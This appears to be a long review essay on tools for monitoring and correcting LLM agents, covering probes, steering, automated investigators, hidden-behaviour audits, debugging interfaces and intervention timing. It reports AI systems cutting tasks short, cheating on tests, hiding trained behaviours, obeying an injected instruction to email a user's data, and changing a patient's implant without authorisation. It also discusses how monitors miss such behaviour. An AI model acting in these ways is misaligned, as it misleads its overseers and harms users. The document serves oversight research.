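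The detector and the correction often can't be the same direction. In the booking run, the detector might be the probe for "about to act without permission", while the correction is a direction for asking the user a question. The detector could also trigger something other than a fixed vector. SAKIKO uses a router to control its corrections, and other systems learn when to insert a message.

Separating the detector from the vector means that either can fail. The vector may not make the agent ask even when the detector is right, and it does harm if the detector fires at the wrong time. With the 5% error rate used earlier, a harmless run of 200 steps has about ten false alarms. Under a conditional rule, each one changes the run, and the altered entries can stay in the key-value cache after the detector stops firing. The agent may then ask Ana a pointless question because of a false alarm several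 sentences earlier.

### Investigators that run the instruments

An AI investigator can work on a recording or a branch, so its mistakes needn't affect the original run. The simplest kind helps a person use tools that would otherwise require code. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant that lets users upload a model and ask questions about it in ordinary language. A language model rewrites the question, and a router sends it to whichever of four specialised agents has the most closely matching description. One agent draws attention patterns, another examines layers and attention heads using TransformerLens, a third looks up research papers, and a fourth measures toxicity and bias. The language model that rewrote the question then explains the results.

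In their example, a user asks how Llama 2 attends to other words when it processes "she". The user hasn't supplied a sentence, so the assistant writes one about Maria going to the library, then returns an interactive attention map with an explanation. The user then asks about gender bias, and the assistant switches to the fourth agent, which runs a set of test prompts.

This makes the tools much easier to use, but a single invented sentence is weak evidence of how Llama 2 handles "she" in general. A beginner may not notice that the assistant both chose and explained the evidence. Prasai and colleagues acknowledge that the router needs to be more precise when tools overlap. They demonstrate the system on example questions but report no study of whether users reach better conclusions with it.

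Silico, Goodfire's commercial product, does more of the research itself. The user gives it a goal, and an agent plans experiments, runs them across many machines, monitors them and returns results for the user to inspect. Its tools include probes, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Silico began as an internal tool and costs companies $1,000 a month per user, while a project staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can cost millions.

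Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks Silico looks useful but objects to Goodfire calling this work engineering. He says in *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* that the company is "adding precision to the alchemy". Goodfire's product page has no figures for how often the agent's conclusions are right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes how Anthropic used both fixed probes and a Claude investigator to monitor Mythos 5 during training. The probes checked every transcript for dishonesty, various emotions and other concerns during most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Claude-based software grouped and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and people reviewed the most worrying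 ones. The Claude investigator also examined the concerning transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder, for signs that the model's activations didn't match its stated reasoning.

In one run, Mythos 5 was told to search a knowledge base exhaustively. It made one tool call, declared that there were no relevant papers, and stopped. A probe for instruction violations flagged the transcript. The autoencoder's descriptions then mentioned running out of tokens, though the model had 2.43 million left. The transcript alone showed that the search was too short, but the descriptions suggested a reason. Anthropic warns that even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it acts on that concept.

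The labels on the detectors can be misleading too. A probe labeled as detecting boredom was useful because it flagged a run in which the model had copied from a reference solution it found in a code repository's history.

### Do investigators reach the right conclusions?

Researchers can test an automated investigator by having it repeat published research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it what individual components of small language models do. The agent could use the logit lens, view attention patterns, and replace activations with ones from another prompt. They tested it on 143 components from six tasks that experts had already analysed. In each round, the agent looked at its latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments. It made an average of 14 tool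 calls per component.

The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the experts', but so did those from a much simpler system, in which Claude saw one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve its explanations.

The agreement was also weaker evidence than it seemed. One of the tasks, in which a model must choose between two names, is well known. When the researchers asked Claude about it without giving any experimental results, Claude recited which attention heads were involved and what they did. It hadn't mentioned recognising the task while working as the agent.

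To find out how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, so Claude was using the evidence at least partly. With fewer shuffled results, accuracy barely changed. Claude may have been recovering the real pattern from noisy data or remembering the answer.

The published answers aren't always reliable either. Experts had labelled one head as attending to the previous token, but in a check of 150 texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

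Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. This gives a distance between heads, which they use to score how well an investigator has grouped them, though not whether the investigator's explanations of the groups are right. A positive score means heads tend to be closer to others in their own group than to those in the nearest other group. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, so it usually did better than chance but worse than the experts.

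Finding a hidden problem is closer to what the user of a monitoring tool needs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times per model with each tool.

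| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically written text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many forced beginnings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only text. For each one, another model wrote a varied set of prompts, so the investigator didn't have to think of them. Without this help, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

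The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had fairly weak training against confessing. The tools made little difference when the models had learned from example conversations instead. With stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

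Internal tools did help in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. But two of the text-only tools led to 15 successes on the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for making the model continue raw text, it never used it. Other tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to problems they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator also sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that gave the expected test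 answers. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes an AI agent with a dashboard can find the answer on its own, but they don't rule out better investigators. Haiku 4.5 is a weak model by current standards, and the researchers say that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents become more capable. All the main results also come from one base model with implanted behaviours, which may be easier to find than problems that arise during ordinary training. On the other hand, the scoring was generous, since an investigator could count as successful after giving a person ten guesses, nine of them wrong.

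### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Automatic steering also raises the question of whether to tell the user. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards for several sensitive subjects. When a request concerned cybersecurity or biology, a less powerful model would answer and the user would see a notice. When it concerned building frontier language models, Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness without the user seeing this, according to the original system card. The blogger thezvi quotes the card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, where the methods listed are ones "such as prompt modification, steering vectors", or a small change to the weights. The company expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

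Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's later explanation for hiding the intervention. Anthropic said that people can reword a request until it gets past a visible safeguard, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and interfere with fewer harmless requests.

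Critics objected that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for the model's best work. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that the episode paints Anthropic as "anti-science" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back.

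The most convincing objection is about trust. thezvi argues that even if the safeguard affected very few requests, far more people would wonder whether it had affected theirs, and would suspect it whenever they got an odd answer about machine learning. He thinks a visible safeguard that triggered ten times as often would do less harm.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days, apologised, and called it "the wrong tradeoff". In its apps, flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see the switch. Developers who connect their own software receive a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have another model answer instead. The company warned that the change would cause more false positives while it improved the detectors.

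That is a real drawback, but disclosure is still better for anyone studying an agent's run. Suppose hidden steering makes a coding agent fail at step 40. Its developer might spend days looking for a bug in the harness, or blame the model for a weakness it doesn't have. A secret edit to the prompt could mislead the developer in the same way, so the problem is the secrecy and not steering in particular. With a visible fallback, the developer can at least record that a different model wrote step 40.

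### What a person can still inspect and override

Nobody can approve every correction a cap makes, since a 300-token step with eight capped layers could have up to 2,400. But someone who runs the model herself can choose the axis, threshold and layers beforehand, log the size of every correction, and review the largest ones afterwards. She can also compare capped and uncapped replies. Neuronpedia has a public demonstration of this for Llama 3.3 70B, where people can try to break the cap in their own conversations. Chanin and colleagues say the cap is "not unbreakable". For an agent, the uncapped branch should start before the first correction, while the cache is still unaffected by the cap.

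A conditional rule leaves more room for human decisions. The detector can pause the harness before the booking call and let the user decide what to do, instead of adding a vector. Ten false alarms in 200 steps would mean about ten unnecessary pauses, far more manageable than approving every step. The user would also see the proposed action in plain text, so she wouldn't need to understand the probe to decide whether the agent should book.

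An automated investigator gives the user the most to check. She can read its prompts, open the raw results, and repeat its main experiment on new runs or with a matched control. The investigator also has to report its failed experiments, because without them she can't judge whether the successful one was a coincidence.

Most people who use closed models can't do any of these things unless the provider offers them. They have only the text of the run and whatever the provider discloses about how it intervened.

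## The view that transcripts and inserted messages are enough

A user who has only the text may still be able to correct a model's mistakes. If the booking agent misreads Ben's free hours, its user can see the mistake in the transcript and insert "Ben is busy on Tuesday morning" before step three. She doesn't need a probe or lens, and this works as well with a closed model as with an open one.

An inserted message changes the model's activations in the same way as any other text. A vector added at layer 20 can produce activations that no text would produce, and nobody can tell from its values what else it has changed. A message may still have bad effects on the agent's behaviour, but a colleague can read it, object to it or remove it before running the agent again. Branching is also easier with messages, because the saved text is enough to rebuild the key-value cache, though not to restore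 external state such as the agent's calendar.

Editing the model's written reasoning is a stronger way to intervene. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from a second decision, which had led to a different action. Over 396 such pairs, the action that matched the transplanted reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning the researchers used, while the action that matched the prompt had 0.13 to 0.17. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar swap with an agent that moves files. The agent's history showed that a file was locked, but the researchers gave it reasoning written for a version in which the file was unlocked. The agent moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases.

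Both edits affected the action but didn't fully control it. Providers of closed models also often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so their customers can usually insert messages but can't make this kind of edit.

### Stepping through a run with AgentStepper

Text is readable without special methods, but there can be a lot of it. Software agents average between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the agent, according to earlier work cited in *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026). AgentStepper is a tool modeled on debuggers, programs that let a developer pause ordinary software and inspect it partway through.

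A developer adds a few calls to the agent's harness, which create up to four breakpoints in each step. At a breakpoint the agent stops, and the developer can edit whatever the harness is about to pass on. She can then advance to the next breakpoint or let the agent run freely. In the booking task, she could make these edits:

| Where the agent pauses | What she can edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | The prompt | Add "check with Ben before booking" |
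| After the model call | The model's response | Replace it with an incomplete tool call to test the harness |
| Before the tool call | The tool or its arguments | Move the meeting from 11:00 to 14:00 |
| After the tool call | The result | Report that the calendar is unavailable |

Changing the tool call corrects the action directly, whatever the model wrote. No steering vector offers that certainty.

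AgentStepper shows the harness's exchanges with the model in one column and its exchanges with the tools in another. A language model summarises each message in a sentence, and the developer can open the full text. AgentStepper also saves a version of the code after every tool call, so the developer can see what the agent changed. Hutter and Pradel added it to three software agents, changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

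Twelve computer science students and PhD candidates took part in a test of AgentStepper. Half used the tool, and the others read the agents' logs in an ordinary code editor. The AgentStepper group scored only slightly higher on questions about what an agent had done (67% compared with 64%), but it found bugs in the agents' harnesses much more often, in six of ten attempts compared with two of twelve. Average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 without it.

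Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference in bug-finding, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on the combined attempts gives a p-value of about 0.07, and even that test treats two attempts by the same person as independent.

All participants looked at finished runs, so the study tested the display but not the breakpoints or live edits. The record of code changes was particularly useful for one bug, in which a tool reported success but its change never reached the code. The developer had to look at the files to discover that the report in the transcript was false.

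Some evidence suggests that people like editing messages. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, which lets users rewind a team of agents and edit the messages between them. Every participant edited at least one message in a 30-minute session, and on average they rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5. The ratings don't show whether the edits led to correct diagnoses.

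### What a chronological log hides

Other tools only help people read transcripts. Desmond, Lee and colleagues (2025) at IBM built *Agent Trajectory Explorer* to turn raw runs into a form that developers can browse and annotate. *AgentGUI* (2026), which presents a newer interface, lists *Agent Trajectory Explorer* among the viewers that can't intervene in an ongoing run.

Atlas is for researchers who come back to a run hours after starting it. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 people who use agents for research, and all had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000.

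*Atlas* shows the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, along with the agent's recorded reasons. The user can trace a finding back to the decision that produced it, and can arrange the papers, experiments and findings in a table, a timeline or several other views.

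Suh and colleagues then had 14 researchers each review two runs on questions they had supplied, one in Atlas and one in a chat window with a document viewer. The runs took 84 minutes on average and contained about 22 deferred options and six ruled-out ones. The chat window's log included the same kinds of options, but participants often missed them because they were scattered through a long narration. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Eight participants used the options the agent had set aside as a list of things to try next.

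Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

So some of what people hope to find in activations may already be in the transcript, unnoticed. The evidence is limited, because Suh and colleagues measured how well participants felt they understood a run, not whether they were right. The tree also can't show an option that the model dropped without writing about it.

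### Predicting failure is not enough

A user who can insert messages has to decide when to do so. The obvious rule is to step in when the run looks likely to fail. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Intervention Paradox* why this can backfire. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without help, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it breaks. Then

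$$\text{change in success rate} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time. Intervening rescued about 12% of the failing runs (*r*) and broke about 56% of the successful ones (*d*). The formula gives a gain in success rate of about 4.5 percentage points (0.107 − 0.062). If an agent with the same *r* and *d* failed only 25% of the time, intervening would lower its success rate by 39 points (0.03 − 0.42). With these values, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time.

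The detector, a small language model that read the run, gave a step from a failing run a higher failure score than a step from a successful run 94% of the time. But acting on its warnings lowered one agent's success rate on a question-answering benchmark from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Nearly all the harm on that benchmark came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed.

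A failure score also doesn't show whether help would work. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looked at ALFWorld runs with failure scores above 0.7. Handing the task to an expert was best in 46% of these cases, and giving up was best in 48%. Better calibration wouldn't separate the two groups, because it wouldn't change the order of the scores.

They then trained the same kind of controller to predict the value of handing over instead of the risk of failure. Its average shortfall from the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on intervention results handed over in fewer runs than one that relied on failure scores (35% versus 48%), but more of its runs succeeded (45% versus 37%).

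### Testing a message at every step

The best measurement of when to intervene comes from Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They used two open models as agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, from WebShop, a simulated online store, and from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They took 1,864 complete runs, went back to every step except the last, inserted a message and let the agent finish. They repeated this with four kinds of message:

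| Message | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Reflection | The model's own assessment of its progress, with an instruction to reflect before every later action |
| Critic feedback | A critique based on checking a copy of the environment, with a corrected next action (the critic can also send nothing) |
| Stronger-model assistance | A next action written by a stronger model, which the agent has to carry out unchanged |
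| Memory-based guidance | A diagnosis and suggested actions, with a note on mistakes the agent has made in other tasks |

Li and colleagues call these messages "steering", but all four are text inserted into the agent's context, and none of them edits activations directly.

The results form what they call a stepwise outcome table. Each entry is

$$\Delta_m(\tau,t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau)$$

where $S(\tau)$ is the original run's score, from 0 to 1, and $S(\tau^{m,t})$ is the score after inserting message *m* after step *t*. The four-step booking run would have three steps to test and four messages, so 12 entries. If the original run booked the wrong time and a critic's message after step two led to the right one, that entry would be 1. If the original run succeeded, every entry would be zero or negative. The full table required about 82,000 continuations, or 44 per run.

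The researchers calculated 14 measures from the model's token probabilities to test whether uncertainty shows when to intervene. For one measure, they asked the model whether its latest step was right and took the probability it assigned to "true". Together, the measures distinguished failing AppWorld runs from successful ones moderately well. When a failing run was compared with a successful one, the failing run received the higher score in up to 73% of comparisons for Gemma and 71% for Qwen.

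But the measures that were best at detecting failure were not the best at finding the step where a message would help. For Qwen, measures that ranked higher on one task tended to rank lower on the other (correlation −0.41). Within a failed run, no measure's ranking of the steps closely matched how much a message at each step actually helped. For memory-based guidance, the highest median correlation was only 0.15.

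Finding the agent's mistake doesn't reliably show where to insert a message either. In recoverable runs, the first step a judge considered wrong was typically in the last third, but messages helped most in the middle. Messages inserted at steps judged wrong helped less than those at steps judged correct. This may be because a mistake often becomes visible only when the agent has few steps left to recover.

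The best moment to intervene also depends on the message. When Li and colleagues ranked the steps of a failed run by how much a given message helped when inserted there, the rankings for different messages correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19. A dashboard that marked one step as the right time to intervene would therefore be misleading unless it also specified the intervention.

A badly timed message can make a run fail. On AppWorld, inserting any kind of message at a random step lowered the average score of runs that would otherwise have succeeded, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. An AppWorld run scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, so at worst nearly a third of Qwen's successful runs became failures.

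### Limiting the harm to successful runs

Li and colleagues used the table to train a monitor called VoS ("Value of Steering"). It predicts how much a message at each step would change the final score, based on the 14 measures and the step number. VoS can roll a finished run back to the step with the highest prediction and send a message there, or it can send one during a run at the first step whose prediction reaches a threshold. It always sends memory-based guidance, because letting it choose between the four messages didn't improve the results.

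The threshold comes from a harm budget, the largest share of successful runs that the monitor should disturb. Suppose 20 of the training runs succeeded. For each one, the software records the highest prediction at any step. With a budget of 10%, it places the threshold between the second and third highest of these 20 numbers, so only two of the runs would have received a message.

Suppose that, of 100 new runs, 60 would succeed without help and 40 would fail. Suppose also that a message breaks a third of the successful runs it reaches and rescues 30% of the failing ones, and that the monitor still reaches half of the failing runs with the 10% budget.

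| | Budget of 10% | Message in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs that get a message | 6 | 60 |
| Successful runs broken | 2 | 20 |
| Failing runs that get a message | 20 | 40 |
| Failing runs rescued | 6 | 12 |
| Final number of successes | 64 | 52 |

The budget helps here only because the monitor can distinguish failing runs from successful ones. If the monitor picked runs at random, it would reach only four failing runs and fix about one of them, while still breaking two successful runs.

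Li and colleagues choose whichever budget between 5% and 30% gives the best score on the training runs. They don't guarantee that the monitor will stay within that budget on new runs.

VoS outperformed the unmodified agent in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent, and timing (during or after the run), by an average of 7.8 percentage points. It also beat the best of five earlier methods in 11 of the 12. But nearly half of the total gain came from Qwen on ALFWorld, where its score rose by 18.6 points when VoS worked during runs and 25.9 when it worked after them. On AppWorld, Qwen gained only about one point. Sending a message in every AppWorld run, at a step chosen using the training runs, lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points.

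Part of the improvement comes from trying again. Rerunning an agent from the same step without any message can change the outcome, even though these agents always picked the most likely token. After Li and colleagues subtracted this effect, Gemma's gain on ALFWorld after finished runs fell from 10.7 points to 5.0, and Qwen's small gain on AppWorld during runs disappeared.

These results only partly support working from the text alone. The messages are text, but VoS uses token probabilities to decide when to send them, and the transcript doesn't include those. Li and colleagues therefore tested only open models. They also tried a version that asks the agent how confident it is, but Gemma stated full confidence at 86% of its steps. On AppWorld, that version gained at most about a third as much as the full monitor.

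A supervisor that reads only the agent's text can do well with the right training. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to watch a search agent, decide when to intervene and write the message. They also call this "steering". With about one message per task, the supervisor raised the agent's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100. Before training, it had added only 1.8 points. The trained supervisor also helped three agents it hadn't encountered in training.

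More messages helped in this case, with a gain of 17.1 points at the highest frequency. The agent was weak, so there were many failures to fix, and the supervisor was a stronger model that had learned which messages improve results. These differences help explain the apparent conflict with VoS's tight budget. How often to intervene depends on how good the messages are. When Shen and colleagues had an untrained supervisor intervene at every handoff in a team of agents, the score fell by 7.1 points, while a trained one raised it by 5.3.

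### When the written reasoning leaves something out

The most serious weakness of working from text is that the written reasoning may omit what drives an action. The booking agent might choose 11:00 because it comes first in the list, then write that it picked a time that suits everyone. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases outside artificial tests in which the reasoning left out important parts of a decision, so a person who read it could not have predicted what the model did.

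People who prefer text can reply that internal readouts also mislead. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, and a natural language autoencoder can describe a document that isn't in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* reports that an evaluator did no better with interpretability tools than with the transcript alone.

Some failures that look like hidden motives are visible in the transcript. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they had stated, but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. A careful reader can catch this mistake by comparing the reasoning with the conclusion.

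This reply is only partly convincing. An unreliable probe could still be useful if its mistakes occur in different runs from those where the text is misleading. If the booking agent's reasoning looks harmless but the probe for acting without permission gives a high score, the user has a reason to check the booking even though the text gave her none.

### Which timing results could apply to steering

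Li and colleagues tested only messages, so their figures can't be used to predict what happens when someone changes activations. Some of the logic still applies to steering. If a run would have earned the full score anyway, a steering vector can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. The formula from Vasudev and colleagues also applies, although *r* and *d* would have to come from steered runs. A harm budget could set the threshold for a conditional steering rule, as it does for VoS.

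Failure signals may also be a poor guide to when steering helps. But the best steps for inserting a message are probably not the best steps for steering with a vector, since there was little overlap even among the steps where the four kinds of message helped.

Researchers could test this by adding steering to the stepwise outcome table as a fifth intervention. For one vector at one layer and one strength, the same runs would require about 20,500 more continuations. Testing every combination of three layers and three strengths would require about 185,000. Researchers would also have to decide how long to apply the vector.

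## Do internal readings reveal what the transcript does not?

An agent's written reasoning can leave out what drove an action, but this supports using internal readouts only if they supply the missing part. Even a very accurate probe may give the user only information she could have read in the transcript. A readout adds something if, on tasks it wasn't trained on, it predicts the agent's next action or the run's outcome more accurately or earlier than a good reader of the same transcript.

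Suppose the probe for acting without permission gives a high score at the start of step three of the booking task. If Ben's calendar says "ask me first" and the agent has already ignored a similar note from Ana, a careful reader of the transcript would already suspect that the agent will act without permission. The score adds information if it is high in runs where the agent goes on to do so and low in runs where it doesn't, even though the transcripts look the same up to that point.

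In an unsteered run, the activations depend only on the model's weights and the tokens it has processed, so they can't contain a fact about the calendar that is in neither the text nor the model's training. They can show how this particular model responds to the text, which someone reading only the transcript has to guess.

Researchers often compare a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples with a language model that reads the transcript and has only a prompt. If the probe does better, the reason may be its training rather than its access to the activations. A capable model trained on the same examples is a much stronger baseline.

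### Harmful answers after harmless-looking reasoning

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) directly compared probes with readers in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. They tried to predict whether the final answers of seven open reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, would be harmful, based on the prompt and the written reasoning. They tested single answers, not agent runs.

The scores here are AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Three language models served as judges and predicted the outcome from the reasoning. The best judge scored between 75.0% and 87.8%, depending on which model wrote the reasoning. Probes trained on each model's reasoning scored between 93.4% and 97.2%.

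The judges had no comparable training, so this gap doesn't show how much the activations helped and how much the labelled examples did. An automatic classifier also decided which answers counted as harmful, and a probe trained on its decisions could learn that classifier's biases. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers trained other probes on existing datasets, by asking the model whether a given text was harmful, and these still beat the best judge for all seven models.

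The method of reading the probe mattered a great deal. Scores from the latest token alone jumped by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, and reached an average AUROC of only 72.0%. A running maximum reached 92.5%. For each number *z* in the probe's intermediate summary, the software keeps the highest value so far:

$$\bar z_t = \max_{i \le t} z_i$$

If *z* is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tokens, the running maximum is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The final score can still fall, because the probe may give some of these numbers a negative weight. A dashboard that reads only the last token of a prompt, like the MIT Media Lab interface, may therefore show a lot of noise.

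The probes were much less reliable on unfamiliar data. For Gemma-4-12B, a probe trained on one collection of harmful requests scored 30.7% on another, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually ranked the harmless case above the harmful one. Chrabąszcz and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the shape of the score curve, including its trend, variability and final level. This raised the result to 80.2% without any labelled examples from the new collection. Across 34 combinations in which the basic probe scored below 70%, the second classifier improved the score by an average of 21.7 points.

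The probes caught about 40% of the cases in which the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases. This is probably the best evidence in these studies that activations contain information a reader of the transcript would miss. However, there were few such cases, and a judge's result on the same ones would make the evidence more convincing.

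Predicting mistakes in mathematics was harder. Basic probes scored between 66% and 76% on one set of problems and between 31% and 76% on another. The curve classifiers did almost as well after 5% of the reasoning as after all of it. They could therefore give early warning of a mistake, though a reader might also guess from the problem alone that the model will get it wrong.

### Unsafe runs in which every message looks harmless

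An agent can do harm without writing anything that looks harmful. For example, it might pay an invoice that the user only asked it to check. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested whether guard models, language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe, can recognise such runs.

They began with 180 pairs of runs that differed only in the definition of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the agent logs in to a social media account. The safe version of the tool has parameters called "username" and "password", while the unsafe version has only "u" and "p", with no descriptions, so the definition doesn't show which one should receive the password.

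Three guards' verdict scores ranked the unsafe run in each pair above the safe one no more often than chance. A direction in the guards' activations, computed from other pairs, ranked the unsafe run higher up to 94% of the time, and a direction in general-purpose models' activations did so up to 98% of the time. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, the direction separated the edited run from the original only 54% of the time, so it responded mainly to edits that affected the agent's action.

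The result shows that guards lose information between their middle layers and their verdicts, but not that the transcript lacks this information. The two runs differ by a few words in a tool definition, which anyone comparing them could see. The direction was also derived from examples of the same kind of edit, an advantage the guards' verdicts did not have.

Jiao and Anderson then built a monitor called TACIT. It passes a whole run through an ordinary language model and classifies that model's activations. They trained it on runs from six benchmarks and tested it on 1,900 others. Their measure is the F1 score,

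$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct flags}}{2 \times \text{correct flags} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

which they compute once with "unsafe" as the flag and once with "safe", and then average. If half the runs are unsafe, a guard that calls everything safe gets 0 and 0.67, for an average of about 33 out of 100.

| Monitor | Based on Qwen3-4B | Based on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Released guard, with its threshold adjusted for each benchmark | 65.5 | 60.9 |
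| Plain probe | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Same model, fine-tuned to write "safe" or "unsafe" | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| Probes combining several layers | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Probes combining several layers of the fine-tuned model | 86.5 | 87.0 |

The released guards are a weak baseline because they were trained on other data. The strongest text baseline in any of these studies is the same model fine-tuned on the same runs, which beat the plain probe by about four points. The more elaborate probes roughly matched it. Adding them to the fine-tuned model gained 2.3 and 1.2 points, so the internal layers held a little information that was not reflected in the written verdict.

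Most of the advantage disappeared on new benchmarks. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the combined probes on Qwen scored 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the best released guard. They didn't repeat this test with the fine-tuned models. They also didn't test general-purpose language models as judges, arguing that the results would depend on the prompt and the reasoning budget. That concern is reasonable, but many users would try a strong model with a good prompt.

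TACIT also never reads the activations of the agent it monitors. It gives the agent's transcript to a second model and reads that model's activations. This lets it monitor agents with closed models, and it returned a verdict in 40 milliseconds, compared with 215 for a guard of the same size that writes out its verdict. But because TACIT's only information about the agent comes from the transcript, its success can't show that an agent's activations reveal something the transcript doesn't.

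TACIT can also score a run in progress. In one example, an agent retrieved a note containing an instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger, and obeyed it. The score rose from 0.31 to 0.98 when the agent searched for the note, well before it sent the email. In another, an agent changed the settings of a patient's neural implant without authorisation. The score was already 0.81 when the patient made the request, before the agent had done anything wrong. Stopping runs at that point would have caught this agent early, but it would also have stopped agents that were about to behave properly.

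### Predicting success and tool calls from the agent's own activations

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) read the agent's own activations. Their agent was a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B that worked on household tasks in ALFWorld and on school science experiments in ScienceWorld, a text simulation. To label a step, they let the agent finish the task several times from that point and averaged the final rewards. They compared this average with rewards from known successes and failures, and used the step only if the average fitted one group and not the other. They then trained a separate linear probe for each step and layer.

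On ScienceWorld, the reported probes were right 83% to 100% of the time for familiar kinds of task. For new kinds, accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, with most results between 73% and 80% by steps seven to nine. On ALFWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%.

These figures are less precise than they look. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test cases per step. If 15 of 20 are correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. Leaving out ambiguous steps also makes the task easier.

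The study had no text-only baseline, and someone reading only the transcript might have done well. In one failed run, for example, the transcript plainly shows the agent looking for a roll of paper in a drawer that didn't exist. Kaur and colleagues also steered the agent along the success direction at step three, which raised its accuracy by 1.1%. Methods that need more compute, such as further training, raised it by 2.8% to 6.8%.

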